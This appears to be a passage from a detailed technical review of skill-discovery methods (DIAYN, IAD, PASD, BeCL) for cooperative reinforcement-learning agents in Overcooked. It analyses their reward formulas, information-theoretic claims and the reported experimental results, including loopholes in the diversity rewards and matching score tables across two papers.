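Turning on the spot satisfies both measures. Rewarding actions adds another shortcut, since pressing "interact" at an empty counter can earn reward even though it has no effect. An action-based reward also ignores useful effects that outlast the actions that caused them, such as an onion left on the counter.

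Unlike DIAYN, IAD includes the task reward while learning its skills. With six equally likely skills, the KL term is at most 1.79 per step on average, or 717 over a 400-step game. At the initial weight of 1.0, this maximum equals the reward for about 36 soups. At the final weight of 0.05, it is 36 points, less than the reward for two soups. By the end, the controller therefore gains little by giving up soups to make its skills more distinct. It could still press different buttons for different skills while waiting for a pot, when this doesn't reduce the task reward.

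Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, found a similar loophole in a football simulator. An idle player far from the attack could take random actions, which gave two team strategies a high difference score on an action-based measure even though the attack had not changed. The paper also compares three routes across a five-by-five grid, two close to the diagonal and one along the edge. Some action-based measures scored the two diagonal routes as being as different from each other as one of them was from the edge route, and others scored the diagonal pair as more different. Measures based on which states an agent visits treated all routes with no squares in common as equally different. Measuring the distance between states gave the expected order in both cases.

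Some evidence also favours using actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2021) tested six inputs for a skill discriminator on four tasks with simulated robots. Three inputs generally did best: the action with the state in which the skill began, the action with the next state, and the change in state. The next state alone, which is closest to DIAYN's input, was not among them. As in IAD, the skills were short and the manager trained alongside them. But each robot worked alone, and most of a robot's motor commands move it, whereas a cook in Overcooked can take many actions that have no effect.

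### Is IAD aware of its partner?

IAD's KL reward has no term for the partner's identity, habits or next action, although the IAD paper describes the skills as partner-aware. The reward compares what the controller would do under different skills in the same state. That state includes the partner's position, so the controller can respond to it, but it earns no extra reward for doing so. A cook that presses a different button for each skill at an empty counter can earn the maximum reward with any partner.

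IAD must therefore learn about its partners in other ways. The varied training partners expose it to different habits, the recurrent network can detect those habits over time, and the task reward favours responses that produce soup. HiPT has all three as well, but IAD adds a direct incentive for the controller to keep its skills distinct, which could give the manager a better set of responses to choose from.

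The designers reward actions instead of states because, early in training, the partners are already competent and the agent is not, so the partners cause most of the changes in the kitchen. A reward based on states could then reflect the partners' work more than the agent's.

This is partly right, since a partner that clears away onions can hide what the agent did with them. But a state-based reward gives the agent no credit for changes that happen regardless of its skill, and the state still includes the agent's own position and direction. An action-based reward gives a clearer training signal by leaving out what the partner does, so the argument supports that clarity better than it supports partner awareness.

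The evidence that IAD's skills respond to partners comes mainly from demonstrations in two kitchens. In sessions of about 80 seconds, a person varied how they worked in Cramped Room and which way they walked round Coordination Ring. Plots of the game segments show a separate cluster for each skill, and in the Cramped Room examples, each skill goes with a different pattern of human movement. The clusters are expected, because the reward favours distinct skills. The match with human movement is more relevant, but without a comparison agent it doesn't show that the KL reward produced it.

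IAD scored higher than HiPT in all five kitchens in its designers' own tests. Unlike HiPT, it gives the KL reward to the controller, learns when to stop and uses a different schedule of weights. But the published experiments do not test these changes separately or include a version without the KL reward. The paper's conclusion mentions an analysis of how varied the agent's skills were and how often it switched between them, but neither the results nor the appendices contain one.

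## PASD: comparing the same skill across different partners

IAD rewards an agent for acting differently under each skill. Partner-Aware Skill Discovery (PASD) rewards states, as DIAYN does, but has no discriminator. Instead, it compares states from different games. The reward is higher when states reached under the same skill are similar and states reached under different skills are not. Because each game has its own partner, Ahmad and colleagues expect the comparison to produce skills that reflect how partners behave. Much of the method comes from Behavior Contrastive Learning (BeCL), which Yang and colleagues designed in 2023 for a single agent.

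### BeCL: pairs of states from one skill

BeCL runs each skill twice and picks one state from each run. These two states, S₁ and S₂, are a positive pair, and states from other skills are negatives. An encoder, f, turns each state into a vector of length 1. The similarity of two states is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

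BeCL trains the encoder with a loss called InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The encoder starts with one state, the anchor (s), and has to pick out its positive (s⁺) from a set that also contains the negatives:

L = −ln [ exp(f(s)·f(s⁺)/κ) / Σ exp(f(s)·f(s′)/κ) ].

The sum covers the positive and all the negatives. The temperature κ controls how much differences in similarity matter, and BeCL sets it to 0.5. Here is an example with one positive and two negatives.

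| State compared with the anchor | Similarity | exp(similarity/0.5) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 6.05 | 77.4% |
| First negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 15.6% |
| Second negative | −0.3 | 0.55 | 7.0% |

The loss is −ln 0.774, or 0.257. The agent's reward is the positive's share, 0.774, so the reward is higher when the encoder encodes the two runs of a skill similarly and other skills differently.

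Van den Oord and colleagues also show that the loss gives a lower bound on mutual information. If the encoder chooses among N states, then

I(S₁;S₂) ≥ ln N − L.

In the example, N is 3, so if every anchor had the same loss, the two states would share at least 1.099 − 0.257 = 0.842 nats. But BeCL uses one positive and two negatives when there are two skills. The states come from separate runs that have only the skill in common, so with two skills they can share at most 0.693 nats.

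The bound fails here because its proof assumes negatives are drawn at random from all states, including those of the anchor's own skill. BeCL draws them only from other skills, which makes the positive too easy to identify. With random negatives, even a perfect encoder would sometimes be unable to distinguish the positive from a negative of the same skill. Its average loss would be 0.621 and the bound would be 0.477 nats, which is below the limit.

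*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE estimates mutual information poorly even with the right negatives. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is 2 bits, but InfoNCE can give at most 1.19 bits when the encoder chooses among four states. The paper also reports that a more accurate version of the loss did not improve results on later tasks. The method could therefore still learn good skills with a faulty bound, but that bound can't show that the objective escapes DIAYN's ceiling.

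Yang and colleagues do claim that it escapes. They divide their objective into two parts:

I(S₁;S₂) = I(S₁;S₂;Z) + I(S₁;S₂|Z).

The first part is the information about the skill that the two states share, and the second is any other information they contain about each other. Yang and colleagues argue that the second part rewards the agent for covering more of its environment. With separate runs, however, the second part is zero, because the runs are independent once the skill is known. Yang and colleagues also consider an extreme case where the two states always match, so the objective equals H(S), the entropy of the states. But if each skill always produces a single state, 16 skills can produce at most 16 states.

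BeCL still worked better than DIAYN in practice. In a maze with ten skills, DIAYN's skills were distinct but did not go far, while BeCL's spread into different areas. Very low temperature values made the skills hard to tell apart. On the 12 robot tasks that Laskin and colleagues had used to test CIC, BeCL scored higher than DIAYN on every one and about the same as CIC overall, at 75% of expert performance. BeCL beat CIC on all four tasks with the four-legged robot and trailed it on the other eight. Training can therefore spread skills out even when the best possible score doesn't require it.

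### How PASD works

PASD applies the same comparison to games with different partners:

1. The program runs 30 games in parallel and draws a partner for each from the pool of 16.
2. The agent plays each game with a manager, a controller and a learned stopping rule, as in IAD.
3. The program divides the games into segments and takes a representative state from each.
4. For each anchor state, states from the same skill are positives and states from all other skills are negatives.
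5. An encoder, φ, turns the states into vectors of length 1, and the program calculates a contrastive reward from their similarities.
6. The program combines this with the task reward and updates the manager, controller and stopping rule with PPO.

The encoder's loss has the same form as one in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which extends InfoNCE to several positives per anchor. That method groups images by class, such as "cat", and PASD groups states by skill. If P is the set of positives and N the set of negatives, the agent's reward is

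r_con(s) = (1/|P|) Σ_{s⁺∈P} [ exp(φ(s)·φ(s⁺)/τ) / Σ_{s′∈P∪N} exp(φ(s)·φ(s′)/τ) ],

where τ is the temperature. Both levels of the policy receive this reward, with a weight λ that falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.05 during training. The controller receives r + λr_con at each step, where r is the task reward. The manager receives (1 − λ)r + λr_con, averaged over the steps for which the skill runs. At the start of training, the manager therefore gets no task reward at all.

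The published formulas cap the contrastive reward, and the cap is higher for skills with fewer positives. The positives' shares add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/|P|. With 30 positives, the reward is at most 0.033 per step, or 13 points over a 400-step game, which is less than one soup is worth. With only five positives, it can reach 0.2 per step, which gives the manager a reason to choose neglected skills, as HiPT's influence reward does.

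The other side effect comes from averaging the manager's reward over each segment. The manager's total reward is the sum of these averages, and a 400-step game has 40 of them with 10-step segments but only ten with 40-step segments. The same rewards therefore count four times as much with the shorter segments, so the formula encourages short skills, even though partners' habits take time to show.

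### Two assumptions and a decomposition

Ahmad and colleagues state two assumptions, both adapted from BeCL. The first is that the skill label carries less information than the state, H(Z) < H(S). This is plainly true of six labels and a whole kitchen. They use it to argue that DIAYN's objective reaches its ceiling too easily, but the same ceiling applies to PASD. Given the skill, states from two separate games are independent, so

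I(S₁;S₂) ≤ I(S₁;Z) ≤ H(Z).

With six skills, the limit is again 1.79 nats.

The second assumption is that one state from a skill reveals nearly everything that another would reveal about which skill it was, whichever partners were involved:

I(S₁;Z|S₂) ≈ 0.

This fails when a partner changes the outcome. For example, a partner might block half the attempts of the two skills that pass an onion left or right. If the first state comes from a blocked pass, the skill is still unknown, and a state from another game has a 50% chance of revealing it. On average, the second state adds 0.173 nats of information about the skill.

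Ahmad and colleagues then divide the objective as BeCL does, but add the partner's policy, πᵖ, to the last term:

I(S₁;S₂) = I(S₁;S₂;Z) + I(S₁;S₂|Z,πᵖ).

They describe the first term as what distinguishes the skills and the second as consistency within a skill across similar partners. The equation isn't true in general, because the right side leaves out the information that the states share about the partner. Suppose there are two equally likely partners, each of whom always stands at its own counter, and the skill has no effect. Two states from the same game show the partner at the same counter, so they share 0.693 nats of information. But both terms on the right are zero, because the states reveal nothing about the skill, and nothing more about each other once the partner is known.

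For states from different games, the last term is zero with or without πᵖ. PASD's formal definition also allows pairs of states from the same game. These states can share information about the partner, but comparing them can't show whether a skill is consistent across partners.

### Does the loss ignore the partner?

Nothing in PASD's loss measures how similar two partners are, although Ahmad and colleagues say the method keeps skills consistent across similar partners and distinct across different ones. The loss treats two states as a positive pair if they come from the same skill, even if the partners behave in opposite ways, and as a negative pair if they come from different skills, even with the same partner.

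In the invented kitchen, bringing onions suits partner A but not partner C. If the agent uses that skill with both, the loss still trains the encoder to encode the two games similarly. PASD would need to compare partners too to match its description, as HiPT's designers did when they counted play styles.

Pairing states that share a skill but can have different partners should teach the encoder to ignore the partner. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. An encoder trained on pairs of altered images keeps what the two images always share (content) and discards what can change between them (style). In PASD, the partner can change between the paired states, so its behaviour is part of the style. The proof assumes continuous variables, so it doesn't strictly cover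 a grid kitchen.

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a supervised contrastive loss, the form PASD uses, reaches its minimum, every example in a class has the same vector and the classes are equally far apart. With six skills, any two states from the same skill would have a similarity of 1, and any two from different skills would have a similarity of −0.2. The vector would encode the skill but no differences between partners within it. Lee and colleagues prevent this by adding enough of a second loss that treats each example as its own class, which PASD doesn't have.

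Training may stop well short of that minimum. But *Supervised Contrastive Learning* shows that the positives that are hardest for an encoder to match influence its training most. In PASD, these would include games in which an unusual partner changed what happened, so training would push the encoder hardest to ignore some of the most informative cases.

The next table compares PASD's objective with DIAYN's for two equally likely skills, assuming ideal encoders and discriminators. The PASD column uses states from separate games.

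| How the two skills differ | DIAYN: information about the skill in one state (nats) | PASD: information shared by two states (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Facing one counter or the other | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Passing an onion left or right, with half the attempts blocked | 0.347 | 0.173 |
| Taking the partner's side or the other side, with both cooks visible | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The last row favours PASD, because a skill that depends on the partner can still earn the full reward if the encoder learns to represent whether the two cooks are on the same side. But turning towards a counter, which looks the same with every partner, also earns the full reward. Passing an onion does worse under PASD than under DIAYN, because a blocked pass in either game spoils the comparison. On this measure, PASD is more biased than DIAYN towards behaviour that partners can't affect.

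Changing the loss doesn't remove the risk of shortcuts either. Ahmad and colleagues criticise DIAYN's discriminator for relying on cross-entropy, but van den Oord and colleagues describe InfoNCE as a cross-entropy loss too. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson, Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while ignoring a useful feature. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, and those with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) describes a similar risk for the supervised version of the loss.

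Robinson and colleagues also prove that an encoder discards a feature when every state it compares has the same value for that feature, which suggests a remedy. If PASD compared only states in which the cook faced the same way, direction could no longer earn any reward. But a designer would have to identify each such feature in advance, and the encoder might use another.

### What the manager can add

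An encoder that ignores the partner may still be useful. Partners A and B in the invented kitchen need the same help, so filtering out their walking direction does no harm. On this view, PASD's skills don't have to adapt to the partner, because the manager can learn from the task reward to use a "bring onions" skill with A and B and a different one with C.

The manager has its own recurrent network, so it doesn't need φ to recognise its partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) show in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* that such a network can learn about partners from task reward alone. In their version of Overcooked, partners prepared ingredients and served soup at different speeds, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory.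 The classifiers' accuracy was at chance at the start of a game and rose as the agent saw more of its partner.

The classifiers did much worse with agents that could not assign jobs. PASD's agents can't assign jobs directly, so they may have less reason to learn about their partners. If they do learn about them, the memory and the task reward may be enough to produce that learning without the contrastive reward.

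The manager also affects what the encoder learns. If the manager chooses skills without regard to which way partners walk round Coordination Ring, each skill's positive pairs mix the two directions, and the encoder learns to discard direction. Training favors keeping that information if the manager uses a different skill for each direction.

PASD can therefore learn skills that ignore the partner or skills that go with particular kinds of partner. Both can share the full 0.693 nats, so the contrastive reward favours neither. Sorting partners doesn't guarantee a useful response, because the agent could earn the contrastive reward while standing still, as it could with DIAYN's reward when a manager chooses the skill. This is a particular risk early in training, when the partners already behave in distinct ways and the manager receives no task reward. Later, as λ falls, the controller has to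 learn from the task reward how to respond, and the manager has to learn from it how to sort partners by what they need.

### The embedding maps and trajectories

To show that PASD's skills respond to people, Ahmad and colleagues recorded demonstrations like those in the IAD paper, in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. They divided each game into segments in which one skill was active and turned each segment into two vectors, one for the human's behaviour and one for the agent's. Heatmaps show high similarity between segments from the same skill and low similarity between segments from different skills. A two-dimensional map of the vectors shows a compact cluster for each skill.

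The agent's clusters are evidence against skill collapse, but six skills that differ only in how the agent faces a counter could also form six neat clusters. Ahmad and colleagues found much the same clusters with IAD, which has no contrastive reward, so the maps can't show that this reward produced the clusters.

The human's clusters are more informative, and so are drawings of the two cooks' paths in Cramped Room, which show a different pattern of human movement for each skill. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as the person's behaviour triggering the skill, but the agent's skill could instead be changing how the person moves. Cramped Room has six floor tiles, so an agent that stands by the pot forces the other cook to walk round it. Looking only at what the person did before each change of skill would help to separate the two explanations.

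Mon-Williams and colleagues drew similar maps but compared them with maps from agents that had trained with only one partner or could not assign jobs. They also used a classifier to measure how accurately the partner's speeds could be predicted from the agent's memory. The same kind of classifier could test whether φ retains information about the partner within a single skill. To find out whether the skills matter to the partner, researchers could make the agent use a different skill from the one its manager chose and count how many fewer soups the team makes.

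## The Overcooked comparisons in which DIAYN scored lowest

The main evidence for PASD and IAD is how many soups their agents served with unfamiliar partners. Ahmad and colleagues tested the two methods in almost the same way and compared them with DIAYN, FCP and HiPT. DIAYN came last in all five kitchens, and in three of them its teams served almost no soup.

### How the tests worked

Every agent trained with the same pool of 16 partners for 10 million steps, or 25,000 games of 400 steps each. The researchers varied the partners' style and skill by using a diversity reward like TrajeDi's and including copies saved earlier in training, as in FCP.

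The separate test pool included an early, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each partner, and the agents played from both starting positions. The table shows the average team reward per game.

| Kitchen | DIAYN | HiPT | FCP | PASD | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 33.8 | 117.9 | 137.7 | 165.8 | 173.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.5 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 145.8 | 140.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 22.5 | 96.0 | 83.9 | 101.3 | 115.4 |
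| Counter Circuit | 1.2 | 38.1 | 51.3 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.3 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 46.9 | 44.3 |

Each soup earns 20 points, so DIAYN's score in Cramped Room amounts to about 1.7 soups per game, compared with 5.9 for HiPT, 6.9 for FCP, 8.3 for PASD and 8.6 for IAD. In Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, DIAYN's teams served one soup every 13 to 17 games. PASD led FCP by 2.8 soups per game in Asymmetric Advantages but by only 0.3 in Counter Circuit.

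The agents also played with a human proxy trained on the games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded.

| Kitchen | DIAYN | HiPT | FCP | PASD | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 40.00 | 93.13 | 118.75 | 150.00 | 148.76 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.00 | 66.25 | 80.00 | 112.50 | 124.39 |
| Coordination Ring | 26.25 | 77.50 | 79.38 | 105.63 | 97.35 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.25 | 35.00 | 38.13 | 44.38 | 43.65 |
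| Forced Coordination | 6.30 | 25.20 | 30.75 | 43.80 | 35.43 |

In the first four kitchens, the scores for DIAYN, HiPT, FCP and PASD all match a whole number of soups averaged over 32 games. If each agent played 32 games, DIAYN's team served two soups in total in Counter Circuit, and PASD's team served ten more than FCP's.

The DIAYN, HiPT and FCP scores and their standard deviations are identical in both papers. The papers therefore appear to share one set of baseline runs, so DIAYN's low scores are a single result published twice.

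The standard deviations show how much the average changed between early, half-trained and fully trained partners, not between training runs. FCP's standard deviation in Cramped Room was only 1.0, so, surprisingly, it must have scored almost the same with early partners as with fully trained ones. Neither paper reports how much the results vary with the random seed. DIAYN's deficit is probably too large for that variation to matter, but a lead of a third of a soup might disappear in a second run.

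### Why did DIAYN do so badly?

Both papers attribute DIAYN's low scores to irrelevant differences between states. This is plausible, since six skills can reach DIAYN's maximum reward in Cramped Room just by standing on different tiles. But neither paper describes what DIAYN's skills did or measures which features its discriminator used. The PASD paper also says HiPT and FCP "remain sensitive to redundant state information", although neither method has a discriminator.

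DIAYN also learned its skills in a separate stage with no reward for soup, while the other methods received the task reward as they learned to act. Making and serving one soup takes nine presses of "interact" in the right places: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and serve. Without a task reward, an agent has little reason to learn that sequence, even if its discriminator ignores every trivial detail. For example, a discriminator given only the pot's state would reward skills for leaving different numbers of onions in the pot, but not for serving the soup.

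The second stage could have repaired some of this if the controller kept learning, but the two papers describe that stage differently. The PASD paper says the skills were "fine-tuned for task performance", which suggests that the controller did keep learning. The IAD paper says that the manager used the skills, which could mean that they stayed fixed. In that case, the manager would have had to make soup using six behaviours learned without any reward for making it. Neither paper says how many steps each stage received. If the 10 million steps covered both, DIAYN had less practice at the task than any other method.

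The next table lists the combinations of skill reward and training procedure, with Cramped Room scores for those that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

| Reward for distinct skills | Skills learned first, without task reward | Skills learned together with the task |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN's discriminator | 33.8 | Not tested |
| PASD's comparison of states | Not tested | 165.8 |
| IAD's distinct actions | Not tested | 173.0 |
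| None | No skills to learn | Not tested |

DIAYN differs from the newer methods both in its reward and in training skills in a separate stage, so we can't tell from the scores which difference caused the gap. The most useful missing experiment would be to train on DIAYN's discriminator reward and the task reward jointly, with the same falling weight that PASD and IAD use. If the score rose close to theirs, that would mean the separate stage was the main problem. If it stayed near 34, the discriminator reward would be the more likely cause.

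Another experiment would hide the cook's own position and direction from the discriminator, then train DIAYN again. Higher scores would support the explanation in the papers. Lower scores would be harder to interpret, because the agent might find another trivial difference, or lose skills that depend on where the two cooks stand. Without any new training, researchers could also scramble one input to the trained discriminator at a time and see when it stops recognising the skills. If it still recognised them with the onions, dishes and pots scrambled, but failed with the cook's direction scrambled, that would be direct evidence that the skills differed in a way unrelated to soup.

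It would also help to pair the test partners with an agent that stands still. A capable partner can make soup alone in Cramped Room if nobody is in the way, so DIAYN may have contributed little even to its 33.8 points. The score of 1.5 in Asymmetric Advantages is harder to explain, because each cook has everything needed to make soup on its own side of the kitchen and cannot block the other's path. Either the partners rely on a teammate's help, or the agent spoils their work, for instance by taking finished soups and not serving them. Only the second explanation would mean that DIAYN's skills did active harm.

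### What produced the higher scores?

The papers also do not test whether the new skill rewards produced the gains. Without its contrastive reward, PASD would still have a manager, a controller with a memory, a learned stopping rule and 16 varied partners to practise with. This reduced version might already adapt quite well, since the recurrent agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues learned about their partners from task reward alone. Loo and colleagues did run the equivalent test for HiPT.

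PASD and IAD use very different skill rewards, yet their scores with self-play partners are within about 14 points of each other in every kitchen. The features they share may therefore matter more than either reward. One candidate is the learned stopping rule, which the original HiPT did not have.

Extra rewards during training are another possible cause. Both papers describe the same onion bonus that HiPT used, which gives an agent feedback long before it serves its first soup. The IAD paper says that FCP trained "using only the extrinsic environment reward", but it is unclear whether this includes the bonus. If it doesn't, some of the lead over FCP could come from the bonus.

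PASD also used HiPT's penalty for soups that the partner delivers, which encourages the agent to serve soups itself. The final scores count all soups equally, so an agent could get a high score by doing most of the work itself.

In *Who Is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) found that Overcooked teams with higher task rewards did not necessarily work together better. They paired leading agents with human models and with real people, then measured how much the two players depended on each other's actions. This interdependence was consistently low. They did not test whether either finding applies to PASD or IAD.

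Forced Coordination avoids much of the problem, because neither cook can complete a soup alone. PASD's advantage over FCP there was small. With self-play partners, PASD scored 46.9 and FCP scored 36.7, a difference of half a soup, with standard deviations of 12.3 and 14.4 across the three partner levels. With the human proxy, PASD led by about two-thirds of a soup. These results favour PASD, but they are weaker evidence of better coordination than its large lead in Asymmetric Advantages might suggest.

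### A much shorter training run

Loo and colleagues trained HiPT for a billion steps, 100 times as many as in the 2026 comparisons, and it beat FCP in all five kitchens, both with self-play partners and with a human proxy. In the 2026 comparisons, HiPT trailed FCP in four of the five kitchens with self-play partners and in all five with the proxy.

HiPT and FCP also scored much lower than in the 2023 study. In Asymmetric Advantages with self-play partners, HiPT's score fell from 266.9 to 86.2 and FCP's from 256.7 to 90.6. The two studies used different partner pools, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the weakest test partners in 2023 were untrained networks, which should have made the earlier test harder.

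A short run may hurt HiPT more than FCP because HiPT's manager makes few choices it can learn from. If each skill lasts 30 steps on average, the manager makes about 330,000 choices in 10 million steps, compared with 33 million in a billion steps. The number of skills and the weight on the influence reward could also affect the scores, and the 2026 papers do not report how that weight was set.

The original HiPT agent scored higher than both PASD and IAD in every kitchen, with both kinds of partner. With the human proxy in Coordination Ring, for example, it scored 149, while PASD scored 105.63 and IAD 97.35. Comparisons between studies are rough, but these figures suggest only that PASD and IAD learned more than HiPT from a small amount of experience, which is a more limited conclusion than the papers draw. It is unknown whether they would still be ahead after a full training run.

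A longer run need not take much computing time. Zhang and colleagues used a fast version of Overcooked that runs about 30,000 training steps per second on one Nvidia A100 GPU, so a billion steps would take a little over nine hours. PASD's larger network and its comparisons between states might slow training, but researchers could probably still repeat the main comparison at its original length with several random seeds.

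### Two human studies with the same scores

Each paper also reports a study with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant had one session of about 20 minutes with HiPT and another with the paper's new method, in random order. Both sessions were completed by 19 of the 25 people recruited for the PASD study and 24 of the 30 recruited for the IAD study. Both studies left out FCP to limit fatigue, although it had done better than HiPT with the human proxy in every kitchen.

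| Kitchen | PASD study: HiPT | PASD study: PASD | IAD study: HiPT | IAD study: IAD | Gain over HiPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80.00 | 118.18 | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.36 | 198.18 | 136 | 198 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40.00 | 62.5 | 40 | 63 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35.0 | 20 | 35 | 75% |

(The last column is calculated from the PASD study's figures.)

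The average scores in the two studies are the same to the nearest point. Shared HiPT sessions would explain why the HiPT columns match, but not why two different methods have the same average in all five kitchens, with different numbers of participants. Accidentally copying one table into the other manuscript would produce this pattern, as would reporting one set of games under two names, but it's impossible to tell from the published figures what happened. Neither paper cites the other or comments on the match.

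Both papers also state that the new method improved scores by 22% to 47%. The averages in their tables imply gains of 30% to 75%. The 47% figure is close to the gain in Cramped Room, but no kitchen has a gain of 22%. The discrepancy does not favour the new methods, because the stated gains are smaller than those in the tables.

The number of games behind each average is also uncertain. If scores count only soups, at 20 points each, then 118.18, 136.36 and 198.18 match totals of 65, 75 and 109 soups over 11 games, and none of them could come from one game by each of 19 people. Some participants may not have had a usable game in every kitchen, but the PASD paper does not give the number of games for each kitchen.

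PASD's advantage over HiPT appears substantial, as it exceeds both methods' standard deviations in all five kitchens. However, the paper reports no test of statistical significance, and the HiPT agent in the comparison had a hundredth of its original training.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is a better example of how such a comparison can work. Each participant played with all six agents, including FCP, in random order. The researchers tested whether the score differences were statistically significant and asked participants to rate how well each agent adapted and how often it got in the way.

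Ahmad and colleagues link to an anonymised code repository for each method. The scores from individual human games would answer most of the questions about the tables, since they would show who played, how often and with which agent. Without those scores, the two studies count as at most one comparison with people, and it is unclear whether those people played with PASD or IAD.
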